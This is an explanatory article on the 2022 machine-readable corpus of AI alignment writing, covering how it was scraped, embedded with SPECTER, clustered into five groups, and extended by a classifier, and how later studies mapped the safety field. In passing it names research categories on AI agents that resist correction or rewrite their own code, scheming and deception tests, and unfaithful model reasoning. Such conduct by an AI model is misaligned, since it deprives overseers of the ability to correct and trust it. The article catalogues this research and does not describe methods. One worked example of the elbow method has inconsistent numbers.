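# Researching Alignment Research: the 2022 corpus and map of AI alignment writing

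## The 2022 project and its corpus

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend and avoid harmful outcomes. In June 2022 Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith, Jacques Thibodeau, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds released a machine-readable collection of writing from this field, along with *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a statistical analysis of part of the collection. The paper also appears under the title on its manuscript, *Understanding AI alignment research*. The analysis found that the field was growing fast and sorted the texts it covered into five groups by subject. But the team called the collection their primary output when they announced it on the web forum LessWrong, in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, and they wanted other people to build search services and writing tools on it. This first version,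 the 2022 corpus, contains about 53.6 million words.

### Why alignment writing was hard to find

Much alignment research has never been published in a journal. Its main outlet in 2022 was the Alignment Forum, a curated website opened in October 2018 by the team behind LessWrong, an older and much broader discussion site. In their 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the people who run the Alignment Forum defended the choice of a forum on the grounds that researchers had not yet agreed on the basic questions or on how hard the problem was, and that a forum let them publish at once, rate each other's work in public and share it by link. Kirchner and colleagues accepted that this made exchange faster, but complained that it left the field opaque to outsiders.

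This was an awkward result, because *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) had named easier entry into technical research as one of the forum's core goals, and the forum launched with three new series of introductory posts. But only 50 to 100 people could post directly to it in 2021. Everyone else wrote on LessWrong and hoped that a member would promote the post, or, from August of that year, submitted it to a review queue. Every Alignment Forum post also appeared automatically on LessWrong. People who read only the forum therefore missed any post that hadn't been promoted, but LessWrong readers had to find the alignment posts among everything else.

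Alignment writing was also spread beyond the forums. The team's code repository, *alignment research dataset*, has separate scrapers (programs that download pages and extract their text) for Medium blogs, WordPress blogs, Google Docs, ebooks, reports and audio transcripts. Others cover Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, and Stampy, a volunteer project that answers questions about AI safety.

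The evidence of how much the lack of a map slowed newcomers down is personal testimony. One reader commented under the forum's FAQ that it was the first clear advice they had found in late 2021, and that they had followed its reading list exactly. The list began with *Embedded Agency*, a theoretical series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. The reader found it a confusing introduction and did not realise at first that there was anything important outside the four recommended texts. Kirchner and colleagues also cited Wentworth (2021), who warned in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that independent researchers would have no standard template or agenda to follow. Wentworth thought this was a large advantage for the sort of person the post addressed, so the post is better evidence that the field lacked a map than that the lack did harm.

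Established researchers had similar trouble. In March 2022 the team surveyed 22 people about their working habits and reported the answers in *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*. About half published mainly on the Alignment Forum. One respondent wanted help finding out whether someone had already had the same idea "but with different names for everything", which an ordinary keyword search handles badly. The problem continued after the project. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a newcomer to the field, describes still finding no clear way to locate relevant papers.

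### The team and the lists it started from

The five authors worked together through the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme that groups applicants into small online teams to try safety research. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, Smith had been on an earlier team, which tried to make neural networks easier to interpret by making them more modular. Kirchner was a doctoral student in computational neuroscience in Frankfurt. The group set out to build tools for alignment researchers, and the corpus grew out of that plan. They wanted the data and interfaces to be ready before much stronger language models arrived.

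The team began its collection of research papers with a database that Riedel and Deibel had announced in December 2020 in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. (Kirchner and colleagues date it to early 2020, but *AI Safety Papers*, a website for browsing the database, gives the December date.) TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage of about 360 formal publications that seventeen safety-focused organisations had produced since 2016. They added around 570 other items less systematically, including older work and some blog posts.

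The 2022 corpus inherited the results of Riedel and Deibel's rule for inclusion. They included a paper only if it informed the problem of making transformative AI safe and was written for that reason. They left out papers that would probably have been written anyway. This excluded most work on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model err, because researchers had plenty of other reasons to study them. They generally kept articles on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI. The rule could therefore include one paper and exclude another with similar content, and Riedel and Deibel conceded that judging motive is "inherently subjective".

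The team also drew on lists made for human readers. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, kept a reading list. A writer using the pseudonym Larks had reviewed the output of safety organisations every year since 2016, mainly to help donors decide whom to fund. The Alignment Newsletter, edited by the researcher Rohin Shah, gave short summaries of new work followed by an opinion, and its back issues were available as a spreadsheet.

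None of these offered the full texts in a form that a program could process. Riedel and Deibel had complained that the publication lists on organisations' websites were out of date and hard for automated tools to use, and had asked for machine-readable ones. Their own database provided titles, authors, subject tags and citation counts in machine-readable form, but searching the arguments or training a language model on them also required the full texts.

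### Turning pages, PDFs and recordings into text

The team processed each source differently. For forum posts, they wrote a scraper for GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong and its sister forums. For papers on arXiv, a preprint server, they took the LaTeX source files from which authors typeset their work and used a program called pandoc to convert them into Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and emphasis. *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the guide to version 1.0, lists what the team kept for each paper, including the body text, abstract, authors, dates, subject categories and bibliography.

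PDFs are harder because they record where characters sit on a page but often not which ones form a heading or a footnote. The scripts relied on GROBID, a program that reconstructs the structure of scholarly PDFs. Three other scripts handled books, including one written for a single online textbook. Speech-to-text software transcribed talks and interviews, and volunteers then corrected the transcripts by hand. They were still doing this when version 1.0 came out, so some of its transcripts are likely to be rough. The finished corpus is a single file with one record per line. The fields vary with the source, since a recording, for example, has no journal reference.

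The team decided which papers counted as alignment research, starting with Riedel and Deibel's database and adding papers from other bibliographies or on their own judgement. Kirchner and colleagues describe this step as "very conservative", meaning that they preferred missing relevant papers to including irrelevant ones. They gave the chosen arXiv papers citation level 0 and the papers those cite level 1, whatever their subject. A level-1 paper might be a standard work on reinforcement learning that an alignment paper mentions in passing. The file format also allows for higher citation levels.

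This strictness about arXiv papers did not extend to every source. The repository's folder for Distill, an online journal of machine-learning explanations, contains well-known work on interpreting neural networks and the essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. It also contains *Why Momentum Really Works*, about a standard technique for training models, and a debate on adversarial examples, a subject that Riedel and Deibel mostly excluded. A few of the Distill articles appear to be included twice under slightly different file names.

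The corpus's gaps also follow from the method. Many of the lists dated from 2020 or earlier and nobody had updated them, so they supplied fewer hand-picked papers from later years, when the field was expanding. The team then trained a classifier, a program that scores how closely a text resembles known examples, and used it to add 4,621 arXiv papers, which filled much of this gap. Version 1.0 also left out the Effective Altruism Forum, another site where people discuss AI risk, but the team later extended its scraper to that forum. Some apparent omissions were harmless. When a reader asked about Paul Christiano's blog, a team member replied that they had stopped scraping it halfway after seeing that its posts were already on the Alignment Forum.

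### What the corpus contains

The items in the team's table of sources add up to 41,614.

| Part of the corpus | Items | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | Alignment research |
| arXiv papers, level 0 | 707 | Alignment research, chosen by hand |
| arXiv papers from the classifier | 4,621 | Probable alignment research |
| LessWrong posts | 28,252 | General forum writing, outside the cluster analysis |
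| Everything else | about 5,900 | Level-1 papers for comparison; also books, blogs, reports, newsletters, wikis and transcripts |

LessWrong accounts for about 68% of the items. The paper gives the number of LessWrong posts as 28,259 in its text and 28,252 in its table, thirteen times as many as from the Alignment Forum. The site's subjects include human reasoning, forecasting, science and everyday life. The two counts may overlap because the Alignment Forum copies all its posts to LessWrong. Kirchner and colleagues seem to have considered this when they chose the Alignment Forum and arXiv for their analysis as the two largest "non-redundant" sources.

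The corpus's total size is therefore a poor measure of how much alignment research existed in 2022. *Researching Alignment Research* treated two parts of the corpus as alignment research from the start, and these contain 2,845 items, about 7% of the total. The classifier's additions raise the share to roughly 18%. Some of the remaining books, blogs and reports surely belong as well, but even a generous count leaves most of the corpus outside alignment research.

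The extra material is useful for training a classifier, which needs examples of what alignment research is not. The level-1 papers worked well for this because they are technical papers from neighbouring fields, and so are harder to tell apart from alignment work than randomly chosen papers would be. The balance of material is more of a problem for training a language model. StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, a later version maintained by volunteers, carries a warning that LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk.

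### How a computer compares two texts

The analysis of the corpus and the search tools that people later built on it both depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. In an invented example with only three numbers per text, a paper on training a robot from human ratings gets (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), a forum post on learning what people prefer gets (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and a report on export controls for computer chips gets (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The distance between two texts is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. The robot paper and the forum post differ by 0.1 in each place, so the distance between them is √0.03, or about 0.17. The distance between the robot paper and the export report is √1.29, or about 1.14. A program can use these distances to group the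 first two texts together without understanding what they are about.

Real embeddings are much longer. Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns an article's title and abstract into 768 numbers. Its makers trained it on scientific papers so that a paper's embedding would be close to those of the papers it cites. A person can't interpret the individual numbers, and only the distances between embeddings are useful. A clustering program looks for groups of articles whose embeddings are near one another. A search program computes an embedding for the user's question, or for an article the user already likes, and returns the texts with the nearest embeddings. Those texts need not share any words with the query, which is what the survey respondent who had trouble with different names was asking for. But the distances also reflect how a text is written,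 so a forum post and a formal paper on the same idea can be further apart than their subject would warrant.

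## What the text analysis found

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) analyzed only the Alignment Forum posts and the hand-picked arXiv papers. They turned the opening of each article into numbers, used a program to sort the articles into five groups, and drew the result as a map. The groups are a fair rough guide to what people in the field were writing about in early 2022. The team had weaker evidence for its conclusions about how separate the groups are and how fast the field was growing.

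### From articles to groups

The team used the title and abstract of each arXiv paper. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used their titles and first two to five paragraphs. The SPECTER model then turned each text into 768 numbers.

Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained the model on sets of three scientific papers: a starting paper, a paper that it cites, and a paper that it does not cite. Writing d for the distance between two embeddings, training reduced this penalty:

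max( d(start, cited) − d(start, uncited) + 1, 0 )

The penalty is zero when the uncited paper is at least one unit further from the starting paper than the cited paper is. Some of the uncited papers came from the cited paper's reference list. These were related to the starting paper, but less closely than the cited paper was, so the model had to learn finer distinctions than the one between medicine and physics. The training set had about 684,000 of these triples, all made up of scientific papers. A forum post that opens with an anecdote or a reply to another post is a different kind of text, and nobody has shown how well SPECTER places it.

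The team grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method. The user picks the number of clusters, k, and the program starts with k points called centres. It assigns every article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

SSE = Σ (distance from each article to its nearest centre)²

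The program usually finds a good solution, but not necessarily the best one. Reassuringly, Kirchner and colleagues reported that repeated runs gave much the same clusters.

The team used the "elbow" method to choose k, the number of clusters. For the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, the sum of squared distances to the nearest cluster centre is 65 with one cluster, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. The curve falls steeply up to two clusters and then flattens, which suggests that two is the right number. The team drew this curve for their articles, with up to about 20 clusters, and put the bend at five.

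A curve like this bends even when the data have no clusters. In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) drew the curve for points spread evenly over an area and got much the same shape as for three well-separated groups. Every automatic elbow-finding rule Schubert tried failed on the evenly spread points. K-means always returns as many clusters as the user asks for, so getting five back is no evidence that there were five. Kirchner and colleagues conceded that the number "has a subjective component". They did not report results for four or seven clusters, which would have told readers more about which divisions are firm.

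### The five clusters

The program returned five unnamed groups, which the team named by looking at who had published most in each and skimming some of the articles.

*Agent alignment* concerns AI systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they receive rewards for good results. *Alignment foundations* is theoretical work on the field's basic concepts. *Tool alignment* concerns systems that turn an input into an output without acting on the world. The team's main example was the large language model. *AI governance* covers the politics, economics, military uses and ethics of the transition to advanced AI. *Value alignment* is about working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it.

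| Cluster | Articles | Most prolific authors (articles in the cluster) | Top five authors' combined count, as a share of the cluster |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29) | 29% |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94) | 45% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14) | 13% |
| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11) | 18% |
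| Value alignment | 670 | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29) | 25% |

The sizes add up to 3,201, but the two sources contain only 2,845 articles between them. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the other 356. The scrape dates don't account for them either, because the analysis used forum posts collected on 21 March 2022, and the published corpus used a later scrape from 4 June, which should have had more posts. Duplicates are a possible cause. A team member told a reader that the spreadsheet of arXiv papers contained some, although the scripts were supposed to remove them.

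Different people dominate different clusters, which is some evidence for the grouping because SPECTER's input did not include authors' names. The exception is Stuart Armstrong, who is among the top five authors in four clusters. The team also made word clouds, which show the most common words in each cluster, and found that these agreed with the labels. However, the word clouds use different names for the clusters, with agent alignment appearing as "reinforcement learning", alignment foundations as "agent foundations", tool alignment as "language modeling" and value alignment as "value learning".

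The choice of name matters for the first cluster because "agent alignment" is a safety problem, while "reinforcement learning" is a technique that most of its users study for other reasons. "Reinforcement learning" seems to fit at least as well. Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, the cluster's two most prolific authors, are best known for teaching robots to perform tasks, and its common words include "reward", "policy" and "robot". The governance label also slightly overstates its cluster's focus on governance. "Research", "risk" and "safety" are all more prominent in the word cloud than "governance", so the cluster probably includes a good deal of general discussion about the field.

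Even a well-named cluster is only a set of articles with similar wording and subjects. Kirchner and colleagues warned that authors whose articles share a cluster do not necessarily share a method or a research agenda.

### Subject or format?

Articles in the foundations, value alignment and governance clusters came mostly from the Alignment Forum, and those in the agent and tool alignment clusters came mostly from arXiv. The team took this to mean that theorists tend to publish on the forum and applied researchers on arXiv. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the program had partly sorted the articles by format, separating informal posts from formal abstracts. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* lists formatting differences among the method's remaining biases.

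Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, measured how much this sort of bias can harm clustering. They pooled newspaper articles, summaries of bills in the US Congress and executive orders, each already labelled with one of 21 policy topics. They clustered the embeddings with k-means and calculated purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. Then they removed the information about source from the embeddings and clustered again. Purity rose with all ten embedding models they tried, in one case from 0.27 to 0.41. SPECTER was not one of the ten, but it is unlikely to be immune. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, improved results on similar tasks without telling the program which source each text came from.

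Nobody seems to have tried removing the information about source from the 2022 clusters, and the result might be hard to interpret. If theorists prefer the forum, this would also remove some of the information about subject, a problem that Fan and colleagues acknowledge. However, format can't be the whole explanation. Agent and tool alignment together have 1,160 articles, and the team hand-picked only 707 arXiv papers. Even if all 356 unexplained articles were also arXiv papers, the two clusters would still contain some forum posts.

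### Reading the map

The team plotted the articles with UMAP, a program that reduces long lists of numbers to two coordinates. It links each article to its nearest neighbours among the full embeddings, then pulls linked articles together on the page and pushes others apart until the layout settles. The user chooses the number of neighbours. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) explains that a small number preserves fine detail at the expense of the overall shape, and a large number does the reverse. Kirchner and colleagues used 250 neighbours, roughly a twelfth of the collection, so their map favours the overall shape. They reported the same results with other settings, except that the map became unstable below 40 neighbours.

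One reader of the announcement thought the team had run k-means on the two map coordinates, and worried that this would discard important information. One coordinate seemed to track style, academic or blog-like, and the other perhaps tracked time. A team member replied that k-means had used all 768 numbers. The map supports this, because the coloured clusters overlap slightly at their edges, and k-means on two coordinates would have produced clean borders. Any distortion from UMAP therefore did not affect the cluster assignments.

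The team's announcement describes alignment foundations as "largely disconnected" from agent and tool alignment and cites the map as support. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* describes inferring relations between clusters from this kind of map as a common mistake.

That 2025 review found that researchers often read the distances between clusters on UMAP maps as real distances, which UMAP does not preserve. The gap may be real, but measuring it would require the original embeddings or a count of how often the clusters cite one another. When the team later added more arXiv papers, these filled some of the space between foundations and agent alignment, which also weakens the point.

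### Growth and authorship

Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer than 20 articles in 2017 and more than 400 a year by 2022. The rise is too large to be just a result of how the articles were collected, but its exact size is uncertain. The Alignment Forum opened only in 2018, so part of the increase may come from people having a new place to post. Counting articles also gives more weight to questions that are easy to write about, as the team pointed out, and misses work that researchers keep private because they think publishing it would be dangerous.

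Most authors had written fewer than five articles. Six had written more than 60: Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Levine. Forum posts usually had one author and almost never more than four, while three of the arXiv papers had over 60 authors each. The team suggested that this was because the forum did not let all its users add co-authors until 2019, its emphasis on speed discourages large collaborations, and some people listed on arXiv papers may have contributed little.

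To compare how concentrated authorship was in each cluster, the team calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of articles by researcher i, n is the number of researchers and x̄ is the average number of articles per researcher. The formula adds up the differences between all pairs of researchers and scales the total. G is 0 if everyone has written the same number of articles and close to 1 if one person out of many has written everything. For four researchers with 1, 1, 1 and 9 articles, the differences add up to 48 and the denominator is 96, so G is 0.5.

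Alignment foundations had the highest coefficient of the five clusters. Its top five authors' article counts add up to 444, or 45% of the cluster's 988 articles. In tool alignment, the top five authors' counts add up to 75, or 13% of 593 articles. The true shares may be lower, because an article by two of the five counts twice. Double counting is probably a smaller problem in foundations, where most articles are forum posts with a single author, and it can't account for the difference between the two clusters.

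The Gini coefficients are harder to compare, because long author lists lower them. Adding ten people with one article each to the example above, as a single paper with many authors might, lowers G from 0.5 to about 0.34, although the most prolific researcher's output hasn't changed. Clusters full of arXiv papers will therefore tend to look more equal than clusters full of forum posts. The simple counts still support the team's description of foundations research as the work of comparatively few people.

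### The classifier and the papers it added

The first version of the growth chart showed the number of arXiv papers falling sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. The drop was an artifact of the outdated lists used to collect the papers, as a team member explained to a reader. To find the missing papers, the team trained a logistic regression classifier. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers representing a paper by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

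The team used the level-0 papers, which it had judged to be alignment research, as positive examples and the level-1 papers, which the level-0 papers cite, as negative ones. It trained the classifier on 80% of each group and tested it on the rest. The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.75, which means it would score a random level-0 paper above a random level-1 paper three times out of four. Guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would get 1. Kirchner and colleagues called 0.75 good performance, but it is a middling score for a program that will select papers without human supervision.

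Some of the level-1 papers used as negative examples were probably alignment research too, because the team had been strict about which papers counted as level 0. The classifier would then have been marked wrong for identifying them as such, so its true accuracy could be better than its score of 0.75 indicates. It could also have learned to reject some of the papers that the team wanted.

In two less demanding tests, the classifier rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers and accepted Alignment Forum posts. The second result is more impressive because the classifier had been trained only on arXiv papers, though it might have been responding partly to the posts' discursive style.

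The team then scored every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence. Most scored near 0 and a smaller group near 1. After looking at the scores of forum posts and skimming some of the papers, they set the cutoff at 75%. They added the 4,621 papers above it, more than six times as many as they had chosen by hand.

Researching Alignment Research does not report the classifier's precision, the share of the added papers that really are alignment research. Precision can't be calculated from the AUC alone, because it also depends on how rare alignment papers are. For example, in a hypothetical section of 50,000 papers, of which 1,000 are relevant, a cutoff that lets through 60% of the relevant papers and 5% of the others would select 600 relevant papers and 2,450 irrelevant ones. Only about one in five of the selected papers would be relevant. The real precision may be much higher,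 and the skimming should have revealed if it was very low. Checking a random sample of 200 added papers by hand would have given a reliable estimate.

With the new papers included, arXiv publications rose about as fast as forum posts. This corrects the false decline, but it is weak evidence for how fast alignment research was growing on arXiv. AI research was growing quickly overall, so a classifier that wrongly accepted a constant share of cs.AI papers would also have produced a rising curve.

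The team redrew the UMAP map with the new papers included and found that the five original clusters still occupied separate regions, which they took as a sign that the clustering was stable. This is a lenient test, because SPECTER computes each embedding from that article's text alone. Adding papers doesn't change the old embeddings, so groups that were separate before will usually look separate again. A reader asked whether the clusters might have come out differently if the missing papers had been included from the start. The team member who replied thought the redrawn map was "pretty neat", but agreed that the clusters might look slightly different if they ran k-means again. The difference could be larger than that, since the new papers would make up about three fifths of the enlarged collection and would pull the cluster centres towards the papers the classifier had selected.

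## How later studies have mapped the field

The five clusters are based on the documents chosen for the 2022 corpus, and later studies of other documents have divided the field quite differently. Some of the differences reflect changes in the field since 2022, especially the rise of large language models. Many others come from each study's rules for which documents to include.

Four months before the 2022 corpus came out, Toner and Acharya (2022) published a contrasting map in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They looked for safety research in a map of the scientific literature kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which groups papers by their citations and ignores their wording. They picked out AI clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used terms from a safety word list, then read titles and abstracts to discard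 clusters that were mostly about something else. This left eight clusters, containing 15,197 papers, on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having a system learn what its objective should be). The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. It is bigger than the whole collection of 2,845 articles behind the 2022 clusters, and the database the 2022 team started from had mostly excluded adversarial examples. The CSET method also has gaps, since Toner and Acharya searched for only three technical topics and expected to have missed safety papers scattered through clusters on ordinary machine learning.

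### Peer-reviewed research

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) challenged the idea that AI safety is mainly about preventing human extinction. On 1 November 2023 they searched the academic indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a stage in a system's life, such as training or operation. The search found 2,666 papers. They found another 117, including some preprints, by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading through the results, they kept 383, excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or had lessons for only one narrow application.

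Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped these papers with VOSviewer, a program that links terms that occur in the same title or abstract and groups those that often occur together. The resulting clusters are sets of words, unlike the 2022 clusters, which are sets of articles. They found four clusters: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (mostly classifying things correctly despite bad data), and adversarial attacks. They matched each to an older safety discipline. For example, safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, and defending against attacks resembles cybersecurity.

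They also sorted the papers by hand into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which includes mislabelled training data. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which covers agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction and includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

The review is good evidence that a large body of published safety work has little to do with extinction, but much weaker evidence of how large a share of the field that work makes up. A search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness to noise, and the pair acknowledge that their search did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh makes the practical argument that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines engineers who are already fixing today's brittle systems. This objection does not undermine that argument,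 which requires only that such engineers exist.

Riedel and Deibel had also selected papers by motive, but they required a concern with transformative AI, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accepted any clear need for safe AI. As a result, papers on adversarial examples are mostly missing from Riedel and Deibel's collection but form their own cluster in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's.

### Adding preprints

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh filled part of the gap in their next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. AI ethics deals with issues such as fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use. For ethics, they took every paper from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended their earlier collection with papers from 35 labs and individual researchers,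 including Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

They cited *Researching Alignment Research* for the point that new safety work often comes out as preprints and blog posts, then added preprints but still no forum posts. Even if all 383 papers from the first review remained, they would make up little more than a fifth of the safety collection, so its contents now depend mostly on the choice of labs.

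Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried a method much like the 2022 one, clustering the papers' embeddings with a program called BERTopic. They found the output too coarse for detailed analysis and used it only to help them draw up categories. One of them then assigned each paper up to three categories by hand, based on its title and abstract, and nobody else checked the labels. In the embeddings, safety and ethics papers also appeared to become more alike over time, but the pair warned that this may only reflect AI writing tools making prose more uniform.

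The safety and ethics papers shared several concerns, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Only the safety papers discussed self-improving agents or language models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer, while racial disparity and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions came up only in the ethics papers.

A language model then scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. It classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent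 check. The broad result probably doesn't depend on fine distinctions in scoring, though, since the model found no reference to the other field in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

Corm, the newcomer who had struggled to find relevant papers, handed even more of the work to Claude, Anthropic's language model. For a 2026 database, Corm asked Claude to find as many safety papers and existing lists of them as it could, which produced about 350 papers. Corm then gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 entries, each with a summary and subject tags.

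The 2022 team had followed citations backward, which mostly leads to background material. Corm followed them forward to later papers that build on the first ones and are more likely to be on the subject. But this method misses any paper that citations don't connect to the others. After a reader asked about two sites that publish interpretability research, Corm found that the database lacked everything from one, the journal Distill, and two papers from the other. Corm also expected gaps in 2020 and 2021, and gave no estimate of how often Claude had misjudged a paper's relevance. The database had few forum posts at first, but Corm has since finished a first attempt at a separate collection of them.

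### Sorting by research agenda

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in an annual series by the consultancy Arb Research, is the only one of these later maps to have covered the Alignment Forum from the start. Its team collected every post there from the year to the end of November 2025, LessWrong posts about AI, arXiv papers that used phrases such as "AI safety", and all papers by about 120 researchers. This produced 3,300 candidate links, according to *Methodology*, the team's account of its process. A language model filtered out irrelevant links, and people then reviewed the rest, kept about 800, and sorted them into some 70 research agendas.

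The team grouped work into an agenda if it had similar methods or aims, or if it came from a recognisable group of people. A paper can appear under more than one agenda. The longest lists are for testing and interpretability, with 57 outputs under red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) and 44 under sparse coding (breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts). Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, has 10.

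The Arb team also tried automated clustering and judged informally, without publishing a comparison, that it "wasn't very good". Still, two teams have now tried automatic grouping and gone back to categories written by people.

Human sorting has problems too. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, and its main division changed from controlling models versus understanding them in 2024 to methods that look inside a model versus methods that don't in 2025. The manual pass also missed some errors. One commenter reported that the review listed all three of their group's outputs with correct links but apparently invented titles. The review's largest omissions, which are policy, strategy and misuse, are deliberate. The team also admits to favouring work that is already clear enough to write up as a paper.

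### Three documents in six maps

The table shows where three hypothetical documents would probably fall in each map: an Alignment Forum post about decision theory, a peer-reviewed paper on training a robot arm to touch things safely, and a 2025 preprint about deception by language models. These placements are inferred from the selection rules and assume that the first two documents appeared during the period each map covers.

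| Map | Forum post on decision theory | Peer-reviewed robotics paper | 2025 preprint on deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Researching Alignment Research* | Alignment foundations | Agent alignment, if it was on arXiv and the team judged it relevant | Too late |
| Toner and Acharya | Absent | Probably absent, unless it cites reward-learning papers | Too late |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Absent | Safe reinforcement learning, if its lessons are general enough | Too late |
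| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | Absent | Unsafe exploration, or risks of physical deployment | Lack of monitoring, if a listed lab released it by 9 July |
| Corm's database | Absent from the papers, perhaps among the posts | Present only if it cites three of the first 350 papers | Very likely present |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | Agent foundations | Probably absent, otherwise reinforcement learning safety | Deception tests, perhaps scheming tests as well |

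The forum post clearly belongs only in the two maps whose makers read the Alignment Forum systematically. The robotics paper fits best in the two maps by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose lab list includes Princeton's Safe Robotics Lab. Its place in the CSET map is doubtful, partly because Toner and Acharya rejected a cluster on robots that move in ways people can predict. The deception preprint is missing from three maps only because their makers had finished collecting material by the end of 2023.

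### What became of the five clusters

Agent alignment has the clearest counterparts. The peer-reviewed papers yielded a group of terms for safe reinforcement learning, and the Shallow Review has an agenda for it, though that agenda has only 11 outputs.

Alignment foundations was the largest cluster in 2022, but it hardly appears in peer-reviewed work, where its subjects fall mainly under the rarest of the eight risk types. In the 2026 comparison of safety and ethics, they are one part of a category for mathematical foundations. The Shallow Review, which includes the forum, gives theory its own section, with separate agendas for agent foundations, corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction) and several other topics.

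Later maps split value alignment across several categories. CSET's reward-learning clusters cover some of it, and the Shallow Review divides it among agendas on learning what people want, on the values models already have and on whose values should count. Safety and ethics researchers also engage with each other most directly on this topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 31% of the papers that tried to bridge the two fields proposed work on moral reasoning, as did about 31% of those that attacked the other field, compared with 10% of disengaged papers.

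No single later category corresponds to tool alignment. Its main example in 2022 was language models, which are now the subject of so much safety research that one category for them would take up most of the Shallow Review. AI governance has no counterpart in the Shallow Review or the CSET clusters because both cover only technical work. It reappears in the 2026 comparison as a concern of both fields.

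Some later categories have no equivalent in the 2022 map. Tests for scheming and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning are missing because they are largely new kinds of work. Adversarial attacks were already the subject of thousands of papers and could have formed a cluster if the corpus had used a different rule for inclusion.

The sizes of these categories can't be compared across maps. K-means put each article in one cluster, VOSviewer grouped words, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave a paper up to three labels, and the Shallow Review can list the same paper under several agendas. Even counts from a single series can mislead. The Shallow Review had about 300 links in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but its team thinks the field is growing by only around 20% a year. The number of links jumped partly because the team "looked harder", according to *Methodology*.

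## Search tools, chatbots and AI research assistants

The team behind the 2022 corpus thought it could be used for search services and writing tools. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, they also suggested that it could help preserve safety research through a global catastrophe. One reader offered to fund copies that people could keep on their phones, and suggested burying some of the phones.

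People did build search tools and chatbots on the corpus. Nobody seems to have measured whether these made alignment research go faster.

### What researchers asked for

The team wanted alignment researchers to be the main users of their tools during the first six months after a much stronger language model came out. They worried that the tools could speed up AI research in general, so they planned to keep most of them private, although the corpus was public.

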